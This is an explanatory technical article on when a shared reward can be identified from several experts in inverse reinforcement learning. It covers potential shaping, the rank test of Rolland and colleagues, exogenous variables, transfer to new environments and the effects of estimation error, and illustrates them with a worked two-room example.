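# Identifying a reward from several experts in inverse reinforcement learning

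## Why one expert's behaviour leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. IRL starts with the behaviour of an expert, an agent that already acts well by its own reward, and searches for that reward. Engineers use it when good behaviour, such as skilled driving, is easier to record than to describe. Economists have long used very similar methods to estimate the preferences of workers, shoppers and firms. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences based on 110 million Google Maps trips.

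Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even a perfect record of one expert in one environment does not determine the reward. A longer record of the same expert does not rule out any more candidates, but records of experts who share a reward and act in different environments sometimes can.

### The set-up

An environment has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). The expert values a unit of reward t steps from now as much as γ^t units today, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Strictly, γ belongs to the expert, but it is convenient to treat it as part of the environment. The reward r(s,a) is a number for each state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

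Suppose an expert moves between two rooms of a house. The states are room 1 and room 2, the actions are "stay" and "switch", both actions always succeed, and γ = 0.5. An observer watches the expert for a long time and finds that it stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2. The observer then tries to infer the expert's reward from these probabilities.

An observer can copy the expert's policy as long as the environment stays the same, but needs the reward to predict what the expert would do if it changed. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) supports this point with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a model of the rules alone fails once a government changes its policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest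 taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Past purchases alone therefore give little direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

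An expert that simply maximised discounted reward would be a poor informant. It would typically take the same best action every time it entered a state, and an observer would learn which action was best but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere would explain its behaviour, because then every action is optimal. So would a reward of one for whatever the expert does and zero for anything else. Most of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises the expected value of

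Σ γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ],

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice in state s, a measure of how random the choice is, and λ > 0 is the weight of this bonus for randomness. The value function V(s) is the discounted total, bonus included, that the expert expects when it starts from s. Write Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') for the worth of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal policy then has the form

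π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ).

Every action has some positive probability, and better actions have more. The probabilities now show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another, since λ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'). In room 1, the expert stays with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, so with λ = 1 its Q-value for staying is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 higher than for switching.

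But those 1.386 units are a difference in Q, which combines the reward for an action with the value of wherever the action leads. The expert may enjoy staying put, or it may want to be in room 1 at the next step. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole identification problem to this combination.

### The one-expert formula

Taking logarithms in the expression for the policy and rearranging gives r(s,a) in terms of π and V. The observer knows π but not V. One might hope that only the true V would give a consistent answer, and Cao and colleagues proved that any function will do. For every policy π with no zero probabilities and every function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward,

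r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'),

for which π is the optimal policy and v is the value function.

To prove that a reward r built from an arbitrary v has v as its value function, let V be r's true value function and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the error. Substituting r into the equation for V shows that exp(g(s)) is an average of terms of the form exp(γ × an average of g), so g(s) lies between γ min g and γ max g. At the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, so min g ≥ 0 because γ is less than 1. The same argument at the state where g is largest gives max g ≤ 0. Hence g is zero everywhere and V = v.

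Counting unknowns gives the same result. The reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers, but the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state, and these are the values v(s). One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because adding a constant c to v adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change anyone's behaviour in any environment. Behaviour can therefore, at best, identify the reward up to a constant, meaning that only a single number added to the reward of every state and action remains unknown. A single expert's behaviour leaves a further |S| − 1 numbers undetermined.

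More data from the same expert would not remove this ambiguity. If the expert keeps returning to every state, an observer can estimate π and T as accurately as desired by counting, and the formula already treats both as known exactly. It also treats λ and the rule by which the expert turns its reward into behaviour as known, which is a generous assumption when the expert is human. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, including continuous ones, so the ambiguity also arises outside small, finite problems.

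In the two-room house |S| = 2, so two numbers are free. Choosing v = (0, 0) means the expert values the two rooms equally, and we call the resulting reward the level reward. Choosing v = (1, 0) makes room 1 worth one unit more than room 2, and we call this the tilted reward. For example, the tilted reward for switching out of room 1 is log 0.2 + 1 − 0.5 × 0 = −0.609.

| | Level reward, v = (0, 0) | Tilted reward, v = (1, 0) |
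|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in room 1 | −0.223 | 0.277 |
| Reward for switching out of room 1 | −1.609 | −0.609 |
| Reward for staying in room 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Reward for switching out of room 2 | −0.693 | −1.193 |
| Probability of staying (room 1, room 2) | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 |

Both rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, but they imply different preferences. Under the level reward, the expert is indifferent between staying and switching in room 2. Under the tilted reward, it clearly dislikes switching out of room 2 but still does so half the time, because room 1 is a better place to be.

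The level reward is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed action probabilities. Rawat and Rust use this "trivial estimator" to show that a perfect fit proves little, since anyone can write it down for any behaviour. Practical IRL algorithms return a single reward by adding a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. The rule does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one.

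### Potential shaping, and what a sticking door reveals

The family of candidates has a simple structure, which computer scientists knew in another form before 2021. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how a designer can add rewards to speed up an agent's learning without changing what it ends up doing. The designer assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s'. Over a whole run, the discounted added rewards cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions don't affect, so the optimal policy stays the same. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment.

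The terms in v in the one-expert formula are such a payment, with Φ = −v, averaged over the states the action might lead to. So two rewards give an entropy-regularised expert the same policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the ambiguity need not reduce to potential shaping if the expert's bonus for randomness takes a mathematical form other than entropy, or if the expert must respect safety constraints.

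Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards depend on the state the agent actually reaches, so they cancel in every environment. A reward of the form r(s,a) does not depend on the next state, so the formula averages the shaping over one environment's transition probabilities. Under other transition probabilities, the averaged shaping rewards no longer cancel.

Suppose the door between the rooms starts to stick, so that "switch" succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Under the level reward, the optimal policy doesn't change, and the expert still stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2. Under the tilted reward, these probabilities become about 0.769 and 0.546. The tilted reward includes an extra half unit for switching out of room 1, which exactly offset the loss of a better room when the door always worked. Now the expert gets the half unit even when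 the door sticks and it keeps the better room, so it tries to switch more often. In room 2, the tilted reward for switching is half a unit lower, to offset the gain from reaching the better room. Switching now reaches that room only half the time, so the deduction is too large and the expert stays more often.

So a second expert with the same reward, but whose door sticks, would let an observer tell the two candidate rewards apart. If that expert stayed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the observer could rule out the tilted reward.

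### The econometricians' version

Economists had described the same ambiguity two decades earlier. Their models of dynamic discrete choice explain variable behaviour without assuming that people prefer randomness. In these models, a person always picks the best option, but the value of each option includes a shock that the person sees and the observer does not. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the resulting behaviour is identical to that of an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations.

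*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) builds on Rust's earlier result that such models are generally not identified, and shows exactly how much must be assumed to identify the utilities. In the two-period case, if we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences regarding one reference alternative, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining alternatives fits the data. Different assumptions about these quantities give a different set of utilities that fits equally well.

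Econometricians usually deal with this by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the modeller specifies in advance. This supplies the |S| missing numbers. Kang calls the step a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and the two-room house supports their view once the door sticks. Setting the reward for staying to zero in both rooms makes the formula return a single reward, with −1.856 for switching out of room 1 and 0.470 for switching out of room 2. This reward also fits the original expert perfectly. With the sticking door, it predicts staying with probability 0.826 in room 1 and 0.457 in room 2. If the level reward is the true one, these predictions err in the opposite direction from those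 of the tilted reward. An anchor does no harm when the aim is to describe behaviour in the old environment, but forecasting behaviour in a new one requires the anchor's assumed reward to be correct.

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one expert is then enough. This assumption is strong, though, and no such reward fits the expert in the two-room house, because an agent whose reward depended only on which room it was in, and who stayed in room 1 four times out of five, would also leave room 2 four times out of five.

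### From two experts to a usable condition

Observing a second environment replaces these assumptions with evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if their environments are what they call value-distinguishing. Write T¹, γ₁ and T², γ₂ for the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments. The condition is that the equation

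v¹(s) − γ₁ Σ T¹(s'|s,a) v¹(s') = v²(s) − γ₂ Σ T²(s'|s,a) v²(s')

can hold for all states and actions only if at least one of the functions v¹ and v² is constant. The reasoning behind it is fairly direct. If two rewards both fit both experts, their difference must be a potential shaping in each environment, which is what the equation expresses. If a constant function is the only way to satisfy it on one side, the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

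The value-distinguishing condition applies to every possible pair of functions, which makes it hard to check for two actual environments. This problem was the starting point of *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Paul Rolland, Luca Viano, Norman Schürhoff, Boris Nikolov and Volkan Cevher. The paper draws on machine learning and finance. One of its motivating examples is the Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions, whose effect nobody can assess without knowing how much investors want to trade. Rolland and colleagues note that Cao and colleagues did not try to verify the condition in their own experiments, and replace it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a single matrix, which a computer can check directly.

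## Testing whether several experts pin the reward down

The rank test comes from applying the one-expert formula twice. If two experts share a reward r, the formula must give the same r(s,a) in both environments, for every state and action:

λ log π¹(a|s) + v¹(s) − γ₁ Σ T¹(s'|s,a) v¹(s') = λ log π²(a|s) + v²(s) − γ₂ Σ T²(s'|s,a) v²(s').

The observer knows the policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. Only the two value functions v¹ and v² are unknown, which makes 2|S| unknown numbers. Write T_a for the |S| × |S| matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. Collecting the unknowns on the left gives, for each action,

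(I − γ₁T¹_a) v¹ − (I − γ₂T²_a) v² = λ log π²(a|·) − λ log π¹(a|·).

Stacking these equations over all actions gives one linear system, M(v¹, v²) = b. The matrix M has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and b holds the differences between the experts' log-probabilities. The rank of M is the number of linearly independent rows, so the values can vary in 2|S| − rank(M) independent directions without changing M(v¹, v²).

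One such direction always exists. Adding a constant c to the values adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so adding 1/(1 − γ₁) to every entry of v¹ and 1/(1 − γ₂) to every entry of v² raises both sides by one. The rank of M is therefore at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues proved that two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if M has that rank.

This rank is enough because the equations fix v¹ up to a constant when the constant is the only free direction. The one-expert formula then fixes the reward up to a constant.

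For the converse, suppose the rank is lower, so there is a second free direction (w¹, w²). Then w¹ cannot be constant. If it were, (I − γ₂T²_a)w² would be constant too, and because I − γ₂T²_a is invertible, w² would have to be the matching constant, which gives the direction we already had. So w¹ varies between states, and by the same invertibility argument, the resulting change in the reward is not constant either. Both experts' policies remain optimal after this change, so no amount of data from them can distinguish the two rewards, even though they differ by more than a constant.

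*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a geometric version of the test. The potential shapings for each expert's environment form an |S|-dimensional subspace. With two experts, the reward is ambiguous only up to shapings that belong to both subspaces. The pair passes the test when the only shapings in both are the constants.

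The matrix M contains neither the experts' policies nor λ, so an observer can run the test before recording any expert, to check whether a planned second environment is worth adding. For the same reason, Rolland and colleagues were able to extend the test to experts whose bonus for randomness is a strongly convex function of the policy other than entropy. Changing the bonus changes the recovered reward but not M. The theory does not cover an expert that always takes its best action.

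### The two rooms again

Let the first expert live in the house whose door always works and the second in the house whose door sticks half the time, both with γ = 0.5. The matrix M is then:

| Equation | v¹(1) | v¹(2) | v²(1) | v²(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Switch out of room 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Switch out of room 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

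The free directions are the solutions when the right-hand side is zero. The "stay" rows then require v¹ = v² in each room, because staying works the same way in both houses. With v¹ = v², the "switch" rows require the two rooms to have equal values. All four values must therefore be the same constant, which leaves one free direction, so the rank is 3 = 2 × 2 − 1 and the pair passes. If the second door had also worked perfectly, the rank would have been 2 and the second expert would have added no information about the reward.

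Now suppose the observer sees the second expert stay with probability 0.769 in room 1 and 0.546 in room 2. From the "stay" equations, v²(1) is about 0.080 higher than v¹(1), and v²(2) is about 0.177 lower than v¹(2). Substituting these into a "switch" equation gives v¹(1) − v¹(2) = 1, so the shared reward is the tilted one.

### Recovering the reward

The general procedure has four steps.

1. Build M from the two environments and compute its rank. If it is below 2|S| − 1, the reward is not identified up to a constant.
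2. Compute b from the two policies.
3. Solve for the values with the pseudo-inverse of M, which picks the smallest solution when there are infinitely many.
4. Put v¹ into the one-expert formula for the first environment. Doing the same with v² in the second environment should give the same reward.

In the example, the pseudo-inverse returns v¹ ≈ (0.524, −0.476), and the formula then gives the tilted reward minus 0.238 everywhere.

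The pseudocode in Rolland and colleagues' paper has two slips that need correcting. It solves for the values with (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb, but the algorithm reaches that step only when the rank is 2|S| − 1, and MᵀM then has no inverse. In the last step, it adds γΣTv and subtracts v, but both signs should be reversed.

The second slip is easy to miss because testing the result on the first expert would not expose it. The true values with their signs flipped are just another choice of v, so the resulting reward still reproduces that expert's behavior perfectly. In the two-room example, the flipped reward makes room 2 the better room and predicts that the second expert stays with probabilities 0.828 and 0.454, instead of the observed 0.769 and 0.546. The paper's experiments recover the right rewards, so the slips are probably only in the printed text.

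### The equations left over

M has |S||A| rows, but only 2|S| − 1 of them are needed to find the values. The remaining |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 equations are conditions that the two policies must satisfy if the experts share a reward. Two experts can therefore contradict the assumptions, which one expert cannot do. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, which states that under their condition a shared reward "either does not exist, or is identified" up to a constant.

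The two-room example has one spare equation. Adding the two "switch" rows and subtracting the two "stay" rows cancels every value and leaves a condition on the odds of staying, which are the probability of staying divided by the probability of switching. The product of the odds in the two rooms must be the same for both experts. It is 4 × 1 = 4 for the first expert and, up to rounding, also 4 for a second expert who stays with probability 0.769 in room 1 and 0.546 in room 2. If the second expert instead stayed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the product would be 9, and no reward could explain both experts.

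If the check fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which one. The experts may have different rewards or different values of λ, they may not be entropy-regularised, or the observer may have described an environment wrongly.

A passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one. Suppose the first expert has the level reward, while the second has another reward that happens to produce 0.769 and 0.546 in the sticking house. The product is still 4, and the observer would wrongly attribute the tilted reward to both. Such coincidences become less likely as the number of spare equations grows. There are 55 spare equations with 18 states and 5 actions, and 201 in a 100-cell grid with four moves.

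### More experts, and more patient ones

A third expert adds |S| unknown values and |S||A| equations, which set its version of the formula equal to the first expert's. By the same argument, the three experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the enlarged matrix has rank 3|S| − 1. For n experts, the required rank is n|S| − 1.

Three experts can identify the reward even when no two of them can. Suppose each expert acts in a different house with four rooms in a row, joined by three doors, and can stay or move in either direction. All the doors work in the first house, the first two are stuck in the second, and the last two are stuck in the third. If the experts share a discount factor, comparing two houses links the values of two adjacent rooms only if the door between them works in one house but not the other. Any two of these houses differ in exactly two doors, so comparing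 them leaves one room or one pair of rooms unlinked to the rest. Comparing all three houses links every room to its neighbours.

The environments need not differ physically. Two experts can live in the same one and discount the future differently. A free direction must then satisfy

v¹ − v² = T_a (γ₁v¹ − γ₂v²) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side cannot either. Let u = γ₁v¹ − γ₂v². Then T_a u is the expected value of u at the next state, and it must be the same for every action. If only constant functions have that property, u is constant, and so are v¹ and v². In matrix terms, the stacked differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others must have rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They also point out that it is the condition under which a single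 expert identifies a reward that depends only on the state, if such a reward exists.

The two-room house meets this condition because staying and switching lead to different rooms. Intuitively, an impatient expert's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while a patient expert's choices also reflect the value of where they lead. Comparing the two experts separates the immediate reward from that later value.

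Cao and colleagues tested numerically whether a second expert pins the reward down, using a random problem with ten states and five actions. They first fitted a reward to one expert with discount factor 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the expert's policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second expert with discount factor 0.25, the fitted rewards were close to the true reward, up to a constant. They also proved that any two different discount factors are enough in a one-dimensional control problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

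A single expert facing a deadline can provide similar information. At the last step, the expert has no later choices to prepare for, so its behaviour directly reflects its immediate preferences. At earlier steps, its behaviour also depends on what comes later. Cao and colleagues proved that one such expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the value of the final state, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

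The hard part in practice may be finding two people with the same reward but different patience or different surroundings. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while its environment changes, as financial markets constantly do. This makes a shared reward more plausible, but it still assumes that the expert's reward does not change along with the market and that the expert adapts fully to each change. The observer can also create these changes itself. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is a player in a game, and changing its behaviour puts the player who responds to it in different environments.

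### Random problems and a gridworld

Rolland and colleagues first ran the test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix had the required rank of 2|S| − 1 = 35 every time, and in the example they plot, the recovered reward matches the true one up to a constant. This is expected, because with at least two actions the rank is lower only if there is an exact coincidence between the two environments, and randomly drawn transition probabilities almost never produce one. The result confirms that the method works, but it is little evidence that real environments, which have structure, would pass the test.

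In the second test, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 cells, and with probability α it lands on a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. The reward combines a value for each cell with a penalty for each direction: 30 for right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. Two experts with the same discount factor of 0.9 but different values of α, 0.4 and 0.2, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two experts with the same α but different discount factors were also enough.

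### A variable that nobody controls

Some environments fail the test however many experts the observer adds. Suppose the state of the house includes the weather, which changes from day to day regardless of what the expert does or which room it is in. The weather is an exogenous variable. If the expert receives a bonus of one unit for every sunny day, the expected total of these bonuses is the same under every policy, so the expert behaves exactly as it did without them. This remains true if the doors, the climate or the discount factor are different. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state contains an exogenous variable, no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant.

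Any bonus g that depends only on the exogenous variable gives a free direction of the matrix M. If P is the transition matrix of that variable alone, the equation v − γPv = g has a solution in each environment, because γ is less than 1. The two solutions together form the free direction, since they change both sides of every equation by g, whatever the action. If the variable can take m values, there are m independent bonuses, and only one combination of them is the harmless constant.

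*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Thomas Dietterich, George Trimponias and Zhitang Chen, shows that when the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, a policy that is optimal for the remainder is also optimal for the whole reward. A learner can therefore ignore the exogenous part during training, but an observer cannot infer that part from the agent's behavior.

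The observer cannot learn how much the expert likes rain itself, but it may learn that the expert would rather be in room 1 when it rains, because that preference affects the expert's choices. The negative result still covers many of the cases in which people would want to use IRL, because exogenous variables such as customer demand, stock prices or the weather that drives wildfires are common in applied models.

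Rolland and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of corporate investment, which they name after the economists Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited. A firm has some capital and chooses how much to invest, while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states, and the firm has 20 possible actions. The two environments differ only in the volatility of the productivity shocks, which is 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. Identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but the actual rank is 552.

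That leaves 800 − 552 = 248 free directions, and bonuses tied to productivity account for only 20 of them. The other 228 probably arise because investment turns into capital in the same way in both environments. More varied experts might remove many of those 228, but they could not remove the 20 tied to productivity.

### Restricting the reward

We can also assume that the observer knows the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = w·f(s,a), but not the weights w. Rolland and colleagues add d columns to the matrix for the weights, and |S||A| rows that set the first expert's formula equal to w·f(s,a). A spurious change to the reward must now be both a potential shaping in both environments and a combination of the features, which rules out most candidates. If no combination of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly, including the additive constant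 that is usually left undetermined. If some combination is constant, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1 and the additive constant remains unknown.

The firm's reward has three features: its output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1, so the firm values sales and the capital it keeps, and pays for its investment. The enlarged matrix has the maximum rank, 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovers the reward exactly.

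Much of this success comes from the assumption. If a firm's owners also enjoyed booms, apart from any profit, the firm would invest in exactly the same way. The method would return the same three weights and miss this enjoyment, and the spare equations would all still hold. The features rule out such a bonus in advance. They also contain numbers, such as the depreciation rate and the curvature of the production function, that an observer of real firms would have to get from another source.

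The choice of environment still matters when the features are known. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies how a teacher should choose the feedback from which a learner infers a reward, and gives an example with two gridworlds that share their features but have different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first still allows rewards that fail in the second, while feedback in the second yields a reward that works in both. How far the weights can be pinned down depends on which differences in features the available paths can produce. *Learning True Objectives*, a 2024 paper by Mohamad Louai Shehab and colleagues, gives linear-algebra conditions for identifying the reward in tasks with a fixed end, and known features help there too.

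If the features are unknown, one can instead assume that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a single expert with a deadline, whose reward may change over time. Their first version assumes that the reward switches as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, and starts a new interval when none can. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. The resulting reward may not be the true one, since several rewards may need equally few switches and the algorithm picks one of them.

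The second version assumes that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few features, which the method has to find. A matrix with these rewards as its columns therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

Both versions worked well on a grid of 25 cells when the expert's policy was known exactly. In the first version, the algorithm found all five true switches over 50 steps. From recorded behaviour, it found all five with eight million runs, but 3.5 on average with one million and only 1.1 with 200,000. With little data, the preference for simplicity produces a reward that is simpler than the true one.

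## Using the recovered reward in a new environment

An observer doesn't always need to identify the reward up to a constant to predict or train an agent in a new environment. If several rewards fit all the experts and lead to the same policy in the new environment, it doesn't matter which of them the observer picks. A recovered reward transfers to a new environment if its optimal policy there is also optimal for the true reward.

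### The transfer test

Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two experts transfers to a third environment exactly when a third expert there would remove no further ambiguity. Write M₁₂ for the matrix of the rank test on the first two environments, and M₁₂₃ for the enlarged matrix that includes the third. The condition is

rank(M₁₂₃) = rank(M₁₂) + |S|.

If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine the |S| unknown values that the third environment adds. Each additional unit of rank corresponds to a free direction that a third expert would have eliminated.

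The proof again uses potential shaping. Replacing one compatible reward with another does not change the optimal policy in the third environment if and only if their difference is a potential shaping there too. The rank equation holds when every free direction is a potential shaping in the third environment. If one is not, some reward fits both experts perfectly but produces a suboptimal policy in the third environment. The observer needs the third environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, but no expert has to act in it.

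In the earlier example of four rooms in a row, with one discount factor throughout, all three doors work in the first expert's house, but only the door between rooms 3 and 4 works in the second's. The observer therefore cannot distinguish an expert who is neutral about room 4 from one who enjoys being there but dislikes entering and likes leaving by just enough to cancel the enjoyment. M₁₂ has rank 6, one short of the 7 needed for identification.

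In a third house where the last door also works, M₁₂₃ has rank 10 = 6 + 4, so the reward transfers whatever the state of the other two doors. If the last door is stuck, the rank is 11 and the test fails. An agent in room 3 might then avoid pushing the stuck door, because the recovered reward for pushing it still includes a penalty for entering room 4, even though the agent never gets there.

### Winds that nobody controls

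Rolland and colleagues tried the test on WindyGridworld, a version of their 100-cell grid in which wind pushes the agent one extra step. The state records the agent's cell and the wind's direction, which makes 400 states. The wind is an exogenous variable, redrawn at each step from a fixed distribution, so no number of experts can identify the reward. Adding experts from environments with different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert, but not beyond. With four or more experts, the recovered reward passed the transfer test for new wind distributions. An agent trained on it under an unseen distribution adopted the same policy as one trained on the true reward, although the two rewards differed by more than a constant.

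They conjecture that the number four comes from the four wind directions. This is plausible, because any distribution over four directions can be written as a weighted sum of four independent ones. The firm model from the previous section also passes the transfer test for a third environment, where productivity shocks have a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the higher of the two observed values.

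These successes depend on the new agent, like the experts, having no influence over the exogenous variable. Rolland and colleagues don't discuss what happens otherwise, but the answer follows from their theorem. Suppose one candidate reward includes a bonus for sunny days and another an equal bonus for rainy days. Both fit every expert, and both transfer to any house whose inhabitants can't affect the weather. Now suppose that in the new environment one of the actions changes the weather. The two candidates then reward opposite uses of that action, and an agent trained on the wrong one would bring rain to someone who prefers sun. Once actions affect the weather, the bonus is no longer a potential shaping, so the test would detect the problem, but only if the observer's description of the new environment includes this effect. The theorem doesn't cover entirely new actions, because it assumes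 the same states and actions in every environment.

### Other discount factors

Observing two experts with different discount factors in the same physical environment may also not be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that the recovered reward still transfers to every other discount factor above zero if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action gives the same distribution over states. An action that always leaves the state unchanged has this property. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In WindyGridworld, moves fail to commute at the edges of the grid, but two experts were still enough.

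It cannot simply be dropped, though. Their counterexample has three states and two actions that do not commute. M₁₂ has rank 4, while rank(M₁₂₃) − |S| is 5, so a third discount factor would add information that the first two did not.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

So far the observer has known every probability exactly. If the observer has to estimate them, any test based on rank becomes unreliable, because tiny errors can raise the rank of a matrix. Suppose both doors in the two-room example really work half the time. The experts' environments are then identical and the true rank is 2. If the observer estimates the success rates at 0.49 and 0.52, the estimated matrix has rank 3 and the pair appears to pass the test.

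The remedy is to require a margin. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches different directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The smallest singular value of M is always zero, because of the harmless constant. The pair passes the rank test exactly when the second smallest, σ, is positive. Rolland and colleagues proved that the true matrix passes if the estimated one has

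σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where ε bounds the error of each estimated transition matrix in the spectral norm, the most that the error can stretch any vector of length one. Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values, which are what a user should compute. The reasoning is that an error in a matrix cannot move any singular value by more than the norm of the error.

For the house with the working door and the house with the sticking door, σ is about 0.129, so the condition becomes ε < 0.129. An observer who knows how the other actions work would need to know the doors' success rates to within about 6.5 percentage points. This condition is cautious. The pair fails to identify the reward only if the doors work equally well in both houses, so the reward may still be identifiable when the condition isn't met.

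The error ε shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observed moves. With the bound's constants, about 650 moves per action in each house would give the required accuracy with 95 per cent confidence for that house. The bound grows with the number of states, so large environments need far more moves.

### When the experts' policies are estimates

Errors in the policies can do more damage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a case in which the transition probabilities are known exactly and the rank test passes, but the negative of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

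There are two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ = 1. The expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whichever action it takes. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, regardless of the current state and action. In the second, it is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

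In the first environment nothing the expert does matters, so it chooses each action half the time, as would an expert with the negated reward. In the second environment only one choice matters, and only by β. With β = 0.01, the true expert, who wants to leave state 0, takes action 0 there with probability 0.498, while an expert with the negated reward takes it with probability 0.502. An observer would need roughly 50,000 visits to state 0 to reduce the standard error of the estimated probability to half of this gap.

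The rank is 3 for every positive β, which satisfies the rank condition. The observer would find the right reward with unlimited data, but with a realistic amount it could easily settle on a reward with the wrong sign and notice no problem in either environment.

The mistake becomes visible when actions affect the next state. Suppose that in a third environment, an agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 0, from which it always returns to state 1. The agent stays with probability 0.66 under the true reward and 0.36 under the negated reward.

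One of the two original environments mostly leads to state 0 and the other mostly to state 1. This difference is the same for every state and action, so it gives an observer no information about the reward. A difference in what the actions do would help.

### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces, which here are the two environments' subspaces of potential shapings. The first is the smallest angle between a vector from one subspace and a vector from the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. The first principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the two environments fail the rank test.

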